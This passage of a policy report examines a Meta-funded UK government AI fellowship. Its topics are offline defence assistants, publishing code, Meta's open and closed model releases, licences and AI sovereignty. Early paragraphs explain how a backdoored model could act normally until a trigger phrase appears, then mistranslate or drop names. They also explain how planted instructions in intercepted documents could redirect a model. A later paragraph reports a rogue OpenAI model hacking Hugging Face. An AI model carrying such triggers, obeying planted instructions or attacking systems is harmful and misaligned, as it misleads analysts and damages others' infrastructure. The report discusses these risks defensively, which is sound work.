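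Isolating a model does not prevent ordinary errors, and it can make them harder to discover. Millions of people use public chatbots and complain about their mistakes, whereas a secret system might have a few dozen users, who cannot discuss its mistakes with anyone outside. They may also trust the system too readily because of the many security checks around it, although those checks do not test whether its answers are right. Two precautions would be to show the original passage beside every answer and to make analysts record their own view before they see the model's.

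Downloaded weights can also contain hidden flaws. Someone who interfered with a model's training could teach it to behave normally until a particular phrase appeared, and then to mistranslate a sentence or drop a name from a summary. The hash would still match, because it confirms only that the file is the one the developer released. Testers would miss the flaw unless their tests included the phrase. The model's answers could still mislead users even though isolation would prevent it from sending stolen documents to anyone.

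An adversary can also attack the system through the documents it reads. If they expect a machine to process an intercepted message, they can write instructions into it, such as an order to describe the contents as harmless. Language models sometimes follow instructions in text that they were only supposed to translate or summarise. A defence system will routinely handle hostile documents, so its designers should not let it delete files or send messages on its own, even inside the network.

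Finally, an isolated model's knowledge goes out of date, just as a planning tool's would when the law changed. Letting the model search current reports helps if staff keep adding them, but it can still answer from what it learned in training when the search finds nothing.

### Publishing code for secret users

The July 2025 promise to open-source every use case matches a rule much older than the fellowship. Under *Making source code open and reusable*, which the government last updated in 2017, teams must publish new code unless one of a few exceptions applies. The Cabinet Office's *How to store source code* lists exceptions for passwords and digital keys, methods of detecting fraud, and anything that would reveal unannounced policy.

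Some security work can be done in the open. Cryptographers publish their algorithms so that others can look for mistakes, and keep only the keys secret. According to the government blog post *11 barriers to coding in the open and how to overcome them* (2018), Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its National Cyber Security Centre were already working in the open as much as they could.

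Much of an offline assistant could be made public on the same principle. The fellows could publish the search program, the screens that analysts use, the scripts that compress the model, and a set of tests built on invented documents. They would have to withhold the agency's reports, the search index (which contains passages from those reports), and any model weights retrained on secret text. Test results need care too, because speakers of a dialect could benefit from learning that the system handles it poorly. Even the instructions given to the model might reveal what analysts are looking for.

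The simplest way to manage this would be to build the whole tool outside the secret network, using public material such as parliamentary debates, and then copy it in. Government guidance already favours writing code in the open from the start, because checking it all at the end is slow and expensive. But staff inside the network will later fix bugs and add features, and unless someone reviews those changes and adds them to the public version, it will gradually diverge from the one in use.

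AI has also made some public bodies more nervous about publishing code. *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (Digital Health News, 2026) reported that NHS England had told staff to make all its repositories private by default from 11 May 2026 because of concern about AI models. Central government gives the opposite advice in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It accepts that published code can help attackers work faster, but argues that weak systems and slow repairs are the main danger. It advises teams that want to keep code closed to identify the attacker, what publication would add and a realistic path to harm, and to review the decision periodically.

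The fellows could probably make that case for parts of a defence tool, but not for all of it. They would find it harder to give published code the required named owner, maintenance plan and agreed deadlines for fixing serious flaws, because they have only 12 months. Isolation also slows repairs, since staff have to check each fix and carry it in by hand. A publicly known flaw may therefore stay unfixed longer on a secret network than on an ordinary website, although an attacker would need access to the network to exploit it.

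### Isolated clouds and other alternatives

A ministry can keep secret data off the public internet without using open-weight models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell defence and intelligence customers versions of their clouds that have no connection to the public internet, and some of these can host closed models. The customer gets a stronger model than an open one, and the supplier's engineers maintain it.

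In return, the customer gives up some control. It usually cannot move the weights to another company's machines or keep using a version after the contract ends. A supplier may be unable to switch off a disconnected system overnight, the way Anthropic switched off its online service in June, but it can stop sending updates or decline to renew the contract. The stronger model may be worth that risk for finding weaknesses in the ministry's own networks, where open models are furthest behind, but a copy the ministry can keep indefinitely looks like the better choice for translation and document search.

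The government is also paying companies to make models easier to replace. On 2 December 2026 it announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defence company, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite will let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without rebuilding the systems around them, including in difficult conditions on the front line. The Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use its platform. Doubleword, another company, will receive £2 million over 18 months to run open-weight models for the government on computers in Britain. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of output.

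Arondite's contract alone is worth about four times Meta's grant, and both companies will keep the intellectual property they create. The fellows' code would be free for anyone to use, including Arondite. Because the code has no permanent team behind it, it may be most likely to enter military service as a component of a commercial system like Arondite's.

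## April to November 2026: Meta's changing model releases and the question of dependence

Three months into the fellowship year, Meta launched its first major AI model since Llama and kept the weights private. It resumed publishing weights in August. In October it released a much larger open-weight model, a few days after launching a stronger closed one. Meta had funded the fellowship partly to show governments that open models would free them from their suppliers' decisions, and its own release decisions tested that argument.

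### From Llama to Muse

Meta's approach to releasing models began to change before the fellows arrived. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to mixed reviews. According to VentureBeat, the launch ended in admissions of gaming benchmarks and apparently spurred Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to overhaul the company's AI work that summer. He set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. On 30 July 2025, 19 days after the fellowship's launch, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

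The new division's first model was Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls it "purpose-built for Meta's products". The public could use it through Meta's app and website, and a few selected partners could connect their own software to it. Neither this announcement nor Meta's technical post of the same day explains why the company withheld the weights.

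The likely reason is commercial. Few people would have paid for the models Meta gave away, but Muse Spark was good enough to compete. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta had spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for the division. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the best models from Google and OpenAI.

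Meta did not firmly commit to open-sourcing later versions. In its announcement, the company expressed a "hope" of doing so, while Wang wrote of "plans". When VentureBeat asked about Llama, a spokesperson said the current models would remain available but did not say whether Meta would make more.

In July 2026 Meta opened a public preview of Muse Spark 1.1, and Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Weiss (2026). This gave Meta a new interest in the fellowship, because a department that had built a tool around one of its free models might now be a good customer for a stronger, paid one. In January Meta had no AI service to sell to the departments hosting the fellows. There is no sign that it has used the scheme to win customers.

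### The return to open weights

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, more than a year after its last open model. It has 30 billion weights and can run on a PC with one graphics card. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes the release as an attempt to meet demand for AI that runs on people's own devices. Zuckerberg also gave a political reason, saying that Chinese companies were leading in open-weight models and that he wanted the US government to lower the barriers facing American developers.

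Muse Glimmer depends on Meta's closed models because Meta trained it partly on data generated by the Muse Spark series. SiliconANGLE reports that it beat two open models of similar size, from Google and Alibaba, on half of Meta's own set of about two dozen tests.

Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, with 816 billion weights. Meta said that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they liked, that publishing weights helps safety research, and that it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models". But Meta had just released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without publishing its weights.

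Lambert (2026) concludes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 of Muse Spark with extra safety training. Meta had already released version 1.3 when Muse Spark Open came out. The extra training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without a hosted service's filters, and it lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. If Lambert is right, Meta now publishes an older model after it has moved its paying customers to a better one. An older model is still far more useful to a government than none. A department can plan around a delay of a few months if it is predictable, but Meta has not promised a schedule.

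### What the licences allow

Meta has released its open-weight models under different terms. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates a separate acceptable use policy, as does the Llama 4 licence. According to the hosting company Baseten, Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence shared by thousands of software projects. Muse Spark Open has its own new licence, which Lambert summarises.

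| | Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs separate permission | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Nobody | Companies that deploy the model and make over $20 million a month |
| Credit required | "Built with Llama" | Copyright and licence notices | "Built with Muse" |
| Limits on purpose | Acceptable use policy | None in Apache 2.0 | Acceptable use policy |
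| Military use | Banned by the policy, with exceptions for some governments | No ban in Apache 2.0 | Depends on the policy |

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans military uses, warfare and espionage, which on a plain reading would cover much of the work of the defence and national security teams the fellows were to help. Meta announced an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, and extended it to Britain and other close allies. A British defence team could therefore use Llama, but only because Meta had decided to allow it. Before using Muse Spark Open, the same team would need to know whether that model's policy contains a similar ban and whether the exception applies.

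Muse Glimmer has a simpler licence, Apache 2.0, which gives everyone a permanent right to use, change and share the model for any purpose. Nothing in the standard licence would stop the Ministry of Defence from using it, but Baseten also mentions a usage policy, so a careful lawyer would check whether Meta has attached one.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source, rejected Meta's description of Llama as open source mainly because Llama's terms break two rules in that definition. A licence may not discriminate against any person or group, but Llama's user threshold excludes Meta's largest competitors. A licence also may not discriminate against any field of activity, but Llama's policy excludes whole fields. The second rule can be uncomfortable, since a programmer who hates war cannot forbid armies to use a program and still call it open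 source, but it also means that users never have to ask whether the developer approves of their work.

In 2024 the Initiative added a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama fails this test as well. Muse Glimmer probably does too, despite its open-source licence, because outsiders cannot inspect the closed model that produced some of its training data.

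These differences affect what the fellows can publish. The government promised to open-source every use case. If a fellow retrained Muse Glimmer on planning decisions, the government could publish the new weights under Apache 2.0. If the fellow retrained Muse Spark Open instead, Meta's conditions would apply to the retrained model and its outputs, according to Lambert. A council could probably still use the result, since the licence permits internal applications, but a large contractor running the council's systems might need Meta's permission.

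Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. A start-up may reasonably count on that, but a government department would be unwise to do so, particularly for a tool that it wants other governments to copy.

### When a supplier changes course

Muse Spark's closed release did not break any existing tool. A department that had downloaded Llama 3.3 could keep running it under its original licence, whatever terms Meta set for later models.

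The department loses future improvements. Only Meta can make the next Llama, so a tool built on an existing version will fall further behind newer models each month. If researchers find a prompt that reliably makes the model ignore its instructions, Meta may not train a corrected version, and the department would then have to retrain the model itself or block the prompt with a filter.

Other support is safer because it does not come from Meta. The programs that run Llama, such as llama.cpp and vLLM, also run models from many other developers. Llama models had 1.2 billion downloads by early 2026, according to VentureBeat, so many companies have a reason to keep those programs working.

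The fellows' timing was unlucky. When they were presented in January, Meta's newest open model, Llama 4, was already nine months old, and it remained the newest until August. This probably had little effect on the transport project, because a small detector trained on road images does not need a language model. But the developers of the offline assistant for defence analysts did need one, and they had to choose between an ageing Llama model and another company's model.

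Replacing a model is easy at first and gets harder as a team adapts its tool. The program that loads the weights can often stay the same, and Muse Glimmer would fit on any machine that runs Llama 3.3. The engineers then have to adjust the prompts, as they would between versions of Llama, and check that the answers are still in the format the rest of the software requires.

A team that switches from Llama to Muse has to redo any retraining. Engineers often store the results of retraining as an adapter, a small file of adjustments to the original weights, and an adapter made for Llama will not work with Muse. A team that kept its training examples can repeat the retraining in days or weeks. If it kept only the finished model, it may have to collect and label the examples again.

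Testing is likely to take the longest. Suppose a new model answers 84% of 500 test questions correctly and the old one answered 80%. The net gain is 20 questions, but the new model may have fixed 50 old mistakes and introduced 30 new ones. Users who had learned when to distrust the old model would not expect those 30, and in a defence tool someone should examine each of them before the change. The fellows could save their successors much of this work by leaving them the training examples and test questions as well as the code. For a tool that needs a new model every year or two, those files may be more useful than the first version of the software.

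### Chinese models and the American alternatives

By October 2026, a department that wanted the strongest open-weight model would have had to choose a Chinese one. Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam (the first model from the American company Reflection), Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one. He estimates that those two releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

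Muse Spark Open was still behind two Chinese models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, released three months earlier, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, released two months earlier. Lambert placed it close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also Chinese. He still expected it to find many users, because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and quality.

Meta led American developers only briefly. On 3 December, seven weeks after Muse Spark Open came out, Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model. This is good news for governments, which had few strong American alternatives when Meta paused its open releases. By the end of the year, at least three American companies were competing to offer strong open models. Mistral, a French company, had also announced one, though Lambert noted in October that it had not yet released the weights.

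Chinese open models have helped Western companies in emergencies. In July 2026, a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the American website that hosts most open models. Reuters reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because the closed models restricted cyber security work. A British team defending a power network could face the same problem, since a closed model's safeguards may not distinguish between someone studying an attack to stop it and someone planning one.

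The British government has restricted Chinese technology before. In November 2022 it told departments to stop installing surveillance cameras at sensitive sites if they came from companies subject to China's national intelligence law, and in March 2023 it banned TikTok from government devices. Both decisions were largely driven by concern that a company might have to hand over data to the Chinese state. That concern is much weaker for a downloaded model running on an isolated network.

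Testing cannot rule out the risk of a hidden flaw. That risk matters far more for a tool that summarises intelligence about China than for one that sorts complaints about bins, so a single rule for all Chinese models would be either too strict for low-risk uses or too lax for high-risk ones. Licences are a further complication, because Moonshot and other developers have begun to require large companies to share revenue from hosting their models.

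### How much AI should Britain own?

The argument over dependence intensified after American restrictions led to the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026. George Williamson, who previously ran the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, became head of the Alan Turing Institute during 2026. He discussed the issue in an October interview with the Guardian.

In *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, Stan (2026) quotes him as saying, "We shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control." He said AI was already in use in defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare, and warned that "both political and commercial pressures" could cut off access. The Anthropic shutdown is an example of political pressure. Meta's closed release in April shows how commercial pressure can work, though it cut off access only to future models.

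Williamson does not want the Turing to compete with the largest AI companies, whose budgets it could never match. He suggested that it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use. The Turing runs a scheme to build on other countries' open models, but in November its security research centre, CETaS, published a roadmap that proposes a British open-weight model.

Such a model would solve some of the problems the fellows face. British developers would know what data went into it, and could choose a licence that allowed defence work without anyone's permission. But it would need new versions every year. If the funding stopped after the first, departments would have a working model that nobody was improving, as Llama's users did in April.

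In the private sector, the British AI company Cosine is building a model called Lumen Sovereign from scratch with partners that include BT, HSBC and BAE Systems. The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that the company aimed to have the model in use by the end of 2026. Training from scratch avoids inheriting hidden flaws or licence conditions from a foreign developer's model, but it means paying again to develop general abilities, such as fluent English, that anyone can download free in an open-weight model.

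Other groups have asked for more money or a clearer plan:

- Technology executives called for £20 billion of investment in an open letter, reported by Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. The government's own sovereignty plan is worth £1.1 billion, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*.
- UKAI, a trade body, considered the government's approach too fragmented and wanted a unified plan in the autumn Budget, as Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, reports.
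- The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned that Britain could become merely a "high-value AI customer", according to Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*.

Many of the executives and UKAI's members would presumably benefit from public spending on British AI. The Council has less obvious reason to exaggerate, and its advice is more moderate. It wants Britain to have enough influence to pursue its own priorities, and asks for investment at home and trusted access to the leading foreign models, according to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026).

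Some people put access to overseas models first. Oliver Ilott, then DSIT's director general for emerging technology and AI, wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy them, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. He argued that investment in areas such as hardware would earn the country a say in international decisions. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026) questions the instinct to build everything at home and to treat any reliance on partners as a threat. It also warns that countries slow to adopt AI will lose influence abroad and at home.

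A small calculation shows why this view is attractive. Suppose a closed model saves a government official 60 minutes a day and an open one saves 50. Over 250 working days, the open model saves about 208 hours. The closed model would save 240 hours even if it were unavailable for ten of those days. It would have to be unavailable for about 42 days before the open model saved more time.

But the calculation assumes that the only loss from an interruption is the time the model would have saved. That is roughly true for a civil servant drafting letters, who can write them unaided for a fortnight, but not for a team that relies on AI to detect attacks on a hospital's network. Access may also become less reliable without a shutdown. IPPR's *Locked in* reports that the United States asked its AI companies to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute.

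Using both open and closed models would resolve much of the dispute. In the same example, an official who normally used the closed model and switched to the open one during the ten-day interruption would save 248 hours, more than with either alone. The department would have to install and test the open model beforehand, because if it started looking for a replacement on the day of a shutdown, it would probably not have one working within a fortnight. Maintaining a fallback costs much less than training a national model, and the fellows' work on offline systems could contribute to it directly.

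A fallback built on Llama or Kimi would still leave Britain dependent on foreign companies for improvements. This dependence matters less the longer those companies keep publishing strong models. If several of them keep competing to publish such models, a British model would mainly duplicate their work, except where secrecy or a hidden flaw is a serious concern. If they all stopped, as Meta did for 16 months, Britain would need people who could maintain and improve the last good model it had downloaded. Training those people would cost much less than matching Meta's spending, and it is close to what the fellowship was meant to do.

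## What the fellows had delivered by December 2026

By early December 2026 the fellows had less than two months left, and there was no obvious public sign of a finished tool. The best record is from i.AI's own website on 2 July 2026. An archived copy of its list of posts and evaluations, *Insights*, has only one item about the fellows, a post of 18 February welcoming "seven world-class AI researchers". The home page that day, *Building a Better Britain with AI*, featured eleven projects and credited none of them to a fellow. Neither page gives the name, model, licence or test results of anything the fellows had made.

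The February post shows that there were at least seven fellows, two more than the government had named in January. Seven fellows at the maximum of £85,000 each would cost £595,000. In January, Dunton put Meta's grant at about £726,000, so the grant could have covered all seven if the Turing spent no more than about £131,000 on running the scheme.

i.AI's silence is some evidence that the fellows had nothing ready by July, because the team is not shy about its work. It published a post on the June support for open-source developers within nine days of the minister's speech. But July was only five months into the scheme, and researchers often release code and papers together at the end of a project. Any defence tool might never get a public announcement. i.AI could also have absorbed a fellow's work into one of its existing products without saying who wrote it. None of this shows that the fellows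 built nothing, and they may have published code or papers since the summer.

### "From education to policing"

The government gave its fullest later description of the work on 10 June, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke at London Tech Week. Its release, *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026), says i.AI had brought in university experts to build open-source tools for public services, "from education to policing". This describes what the fellows were there to do, but does not say that any tool was working. The release does not mention Meta, the Turing or any specific project.

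The mention of education was new. In January the government had assigned the fellows to transport repairs and to defence and national security, and Ian Murray had mentioned the police only in passing. The June phrase is broad enough to include roads, but it fits defence less well, since few people would call military intelligence a public service. The fellows may have dropped that project, or the government may have preferred not to mention it in a speech to software developers.

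i.AI's home page featured three education projects that could lie behind the phrase. One tests AI tutors that could eventually support up to 450,000 children on free school meals. Another is building data infrastructure for a digital curriculum. The third, called Sovereign Benchmark, is meant to measure whether AI tutors teach effectively, safely and in line with the curriculum.

The benchmark looks the most suitable for a fellow, because a small team of researchers could build it in a year and publish nearly all of it. It is harder than it sounds, though, because teachers would have to write many test cases and agree on how to mark the replies. For example, if a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, an AI tutor that replies "5/6" is right but teaches the pupil very little. A good benchmark would give more credit to a tutor that asked a question to help the pupil see that they had added the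 tops and bottoms separately. Frank Soboczenski's work on trustworthy AI would be useful for this, but there is no public evidence that any fellow worked on the benchmark.

The home page featured nothing on policing, roads or defence, but it showed only a selection of i.AI's projects, so a police tool may have been on one of the fuller lists. "Policing" could mean anything from summarising interview notes to searching video for a suspect. A mistake would have very different consequences in those two cases, so the government should at least say which kind of tool it has in mind.

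### New support for open-source developers

Narayan's speech was mainly about the participants in a hackathon called Hack for Impact, rather than the fellows. DSIT and the chip company NVIDIA had held the hackathon the weekend before the speech, and hundreds of developers had built open-source tools for public services there. The minister offered the developers of the strongest projects computing time, mentoring from i.AI and a new way to advise the government.

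The computing time came to 160,000 GPU-hours on the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded computers for researchers. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work. The government valued this at over £500,000, or a little more than £3 an hour. Each project would get 10,000 to 20,000 hours, according to Alford (2026), in *Open Source AI Builder Pack*, so the fund could support 8 to 16 projects, each with computing worth about £31,000 to £63,000. A server with eight GPUs would use up the smaller allocation in 52 days.

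Mozilla's charitable foundation added £10,000 in cash, to be shared by the teams chosen for mentoring. The developers' board was to advise on DSIT's dealings with open-source developers. Its ten members, all under 30 and based in the UK, would meet ministers and officials at a series of roundtables during 2026, which Narayan would chair. The board was still described as "coming soon" on 19 June, and the government announced the end of DSIT five weeks later.

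The computing was nominally worth about 70% of Meta's grant, but the June package, unlike the grant, pays for hardly any people. Mozilla's £10,000 would cover one fellow at the maximum rate for six weeks. The computing probably required less than £500,000 in new government spending, because it came from machines that the state already funds.

These projects may well need labour most. One winner, Codeborough, helps Londoners find the nearest library, toilet or polling station. It has little need for 10,000 GPU-hours, but someone has to keep the opening times correct. WaitWise looks for NHS patients who have been lost between services while waiting for treatment, and drafts letters to them. To go further, it would need access to patient records and a hospital willing to take responsibility for the letters. i.AI's mentors could help with both, so the mentoring may be more useful than the computing.

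The package reaches people the fellowship excluded, such as freelancers. They could enter the hackathon, but winners had to pass eligibility checks by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) before using the computers.

### How to judge the fellowship

The government promised that the fellows would develop, announce and open-source every use case within the 12 months. It could still keep that promise by publishing everything in January 2027, but outsiders would then have had no chance to find faults while the fellows were still there to fix them.

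Published code is the easiest result to check and probably the least informative. i.AI published the code of Redbox, its chatbot for civil servants, and more than 6,000 of them used it, but in October 2025 i.AI announced that it was closing Redbox down. A better test of the fellows' code would be whether staff at a council that had no part in building it could get it running without the author's help.

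Regular use of a tool matters more than its availability. By June 2026 i.AI had made Extract, its tool for digitising old planning documents, available to every local planning authority in England. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show how many planners use Extract each week. For a road repair tool, the government could report how many repairs councils ordered based on its rankings, and whether highways officers were still using it six months after the fellow left.

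i.AI's best evaluations covered both the time its tools saved and the work people still had to do. For Extract, the team worked with more than 30 planning authorities and analysed over 400 records. It estimated that the tool halves the time needed to create a digital record, but concluded that a person must check and correct its drafts. In a test of Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations, officials identified the main themes in 800 responses faster. They still had to read every response to write the full report, so timing only the sorting would have exaggerated the saving.

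Comparisons also need a baseline. In a Scottish consultation with more than 2,000 responses, expert reviewers analysed every response by hand so that i.AI could check Consult's results against theirs. The fellows could create a similar baseline for roads in a few weeks by asking several engineers to rank the same 200 defects without seeing the software's ranking. If the software disagreed with the engineers no more than they disagreed with one another, it would be good enough to try out.

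To learn whether the rankings save money, a council would have to divide its road network into areas, use the tool in a randomly chosen half and the usual method in the rest, and give both halves the same budget per mile. It could then compare emergency repairs and compensation claims after a winter. The fellowship ends too soon to run this trial, so somebody else would have to.

i.AI's record is most mixed on maintenance. Minute has done well. AI Engineer's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI)*, a conference organiser's profile of the team, reports that 22 councils had piloted it by July 2026 and that the housing ministry's version is called Local Transcribe. The same profile describes ThemeFinder, the open-source package that finds themes in survey responses, as an incubation project whose developers discourage critical uses. That warning is fair for a prototype, but a defence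 analyst could not depend on software that carried it, so a fellow's tool would need a permanent team with a budget before anyone used it for serious work.

The last measure is what happens to the fellows. They all have jobs to go back to, so it would be unfair to count each departure as a failure. i.AI's permanent staff leave too, and i.AI advertises on its *About us* page that former members now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as at the NHS and the Ministry of Justice. It would be fairer to measure whether the permanent staff can change and retest a fellow's tool after the fellow leaves. The Turing also wanted to encourage movement between the Civil Service and outside jobs. The government could measure this by reporting how many fellows later return, even part-time.

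### What similar schemes produced

The closest precedent is the No10 Innovation Fellowship, which also brings outside technologists into government. In September 2024 i.AI described three projects by one of its fellows, Mohamed Ibrahim: Street.AI for reports from citizens, MapSpeaker for visualising cities, and Mimo, a secure offline AI assistant. i.AI presented them as examples of rapid prototyping, so they show that one person can produce several demonstrations, but not that a fellow can deliver a finished service. With Mimo, the government already had a prototype offline assistant 16 months before it announced that the Meta-funded fellows would build AI that runs offline. Another prototype would add little unless it was much better or reached real users.

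The Encode fellowship has reported far more output. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research, pays for it, and the investment firm Pillar VC runs it. ARIA's *The next companies coming out of UK science* (2026) credits the first cohort with more than 50 papers, 25 open-source tools and two new companies. ARIA chose the second cohort from over 1,400 applicants and announced ten fellows and three of the four doctoral students who will join them.

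It would be unfair to judge the Meta-funded fellows against the Encode fellows' 25 tools. Encode fellows work with research laboratories, receive computing power, and have great freedom in what they build. They can publish a tool for other scientists without first persuading a council to change how it repairs roads or moving files onto a secret network. ARIA also counted the tools itself, and a "tool" may be anything from a short script to a large program. The Meta-funded fellowship would achieve more if five councils relied on one good ranking tool than if it produced 25 repositories that nobody used.

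ARIA's definition of success is more useful than its totals. ARIA wants work that sustains itself after the fellowship as a company, a publicly funded institution, or an open-source tool, dataset or benchmark that others in the field adopt. The fellows could meet that standard with a set of British road images or a benchmark for AI tutors, even if their own software did not last.

Imperial College London has instead trained people who already work in government. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* (2025) describes 20 civil servants who spent nine months on projects that included pilot AI tools for the criminal justice system. They probably could not match a computer vision specialist on a hard technical problem, but they already know how their departments work and have no other employer to return to. If the main aim is to leave skills in government, Imperial's model looks better.

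### After the first year

The government does not seem to have announced a second cohort, an extension or an evaluation of the fellowship. In October 2026 UKRI (2026) announced 20 "Turing AI Fellows" under a separate, publicly funded scheme for research on subjects such as personalised medicine and nuclear safety.

The July 2026 reorganisation makes it harder to tell who would decide on a second year. Two days after announcing the end of DSIT, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* puts the taskforce in charge of leading AI adoption across the public sector, which i.AI also works on. The announcement moves the AI Security Institute to the prime minister's new office but mentions neither i.AI nor the fellowship. At the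 end of August, AI Engineer still listed i.AI under the Government Digital Service and DSIT, though that entry may have been out of date.

There is no public evidence that the changes interrupted the fellows' work. They could have caused administrative delays, since a new department may need to renew a data-sharing agreement or reapprove a budget. Narayan, whose department was citing the fellowship in June, kept the AI brief, now leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet, and so has more power than before to continue the fellowship if the fellows' work justifies it.
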